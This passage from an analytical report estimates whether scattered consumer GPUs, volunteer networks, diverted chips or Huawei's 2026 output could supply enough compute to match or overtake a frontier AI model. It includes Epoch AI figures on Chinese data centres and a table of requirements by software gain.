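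Scattered chips are more useful for reinforcement learning, because machines can generate attempts separately and send back only the text. For a 2025 model called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts, using about four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. Scattered chips could also run copies of a finished model. For either job, each machine or small group of machines has to hold a complete model, and holding Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter takes about 60 RTX 4090s. So scattered consumer chips could plausibly support a narrow system smaller than K3, with most of the training done elsewhere. Parity is out of reach unless millions of people join or the software gain is well above 50, and overtaking is out of reach even then.

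### New production outside the leading factories

If the leading chip factories were unavailable, Huawei would be the main alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is 18 times what parity would require at the central gain, but less than 4% of Nvidia's output. At their third-quarter rate, TPU shipments would exceed Huawei's 2026 total in six weeks.

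Much of this output still depends on foreign factories. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of it. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 750,000 use slower memory, and about 240,000 use fast memory made in China. Each chip in this last group is roughly half as fast as an H100, so together they come to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is two and a half times the number needed for parity at a gain of 10, and half the number needed at a gain of 2.

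Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 81,000 H100-equivalents, cost $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts. At 40% utilisation it could do all the computing for parity in 54 days. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a second site has 123,000 and projects 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Both sites appear to run largely on the Ascend 910C. A teardown found that this chip contains processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the two sites are poor evidence of what China could build alone.

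Forty per cent utilisation may also be optimistic, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them to run models rather than train them. If Huawei chips achieved half the normal utilisation, parity would take 96,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger would need about 107 days.

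Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese memory, an eightfold increase in two years. At the recent rate, the largest training runs would grow 25-fold over the same period. Matching a new frontier model with these chips would therefore become harder even as production expanded, though reaching the 2026 level would become easier every year.

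### How the verdict changes with the software gain

The table gives each requirement as a share of one supply. For Folding@home, it shows how many networks of that size the project would need after applying the sixfold penalty.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Narrow system | Parity, gain 50 | Parity, gain 10 | Parity, gain 2 | Overtaking, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, start of 2026 | 15 million | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8% |
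| Chips diverted to China in 2025 | 480,000 | 0.8% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 250% |
| A100s sold since 2022 | 282,000 | 1.4% | 3% | 17% | 85% | 420% |
| H100s and H200s sold by late 2025 | 4.3 million | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 6% | 28% |
| Huawei chips with Chinese memory, 2026 | 120,000 | 3% | 8% | 40% | 200% | 980% |
| Volunteer networks like Folding@home | 1,000 each | 4 | 10 | 48 | 240 | 1,200 |

A project could probably get 1% or 2% of a supply through money or persistence, and perhaps 10% with a government's backing. To get much more, it would have to control the supply. By that rough standard, every route except volunteers could provide enough chips for the narrow system. Parity at a gain of 50 is almost as easy. At a gain of 10, diversion is borderline, getting enough A100s would be difficult, and getting enough of Huawei's independent output would require a decision by the Chinese state.

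With a software gain of 2, a reserve or second-hand H100s would be the only realistic choices, and with no software gain the project would need as many chips as the whole diverted flow of 2025. Combining routes helps less than the table suggests, because different types of chips run more slowly together and the same H100 may be counted under several routes. Extending the project helps more. Spreading the work over a year instead of 90 days divides every parity figure by four, so a gain of 2 over a year is about as demanding as a gain of 8 over 90 days.
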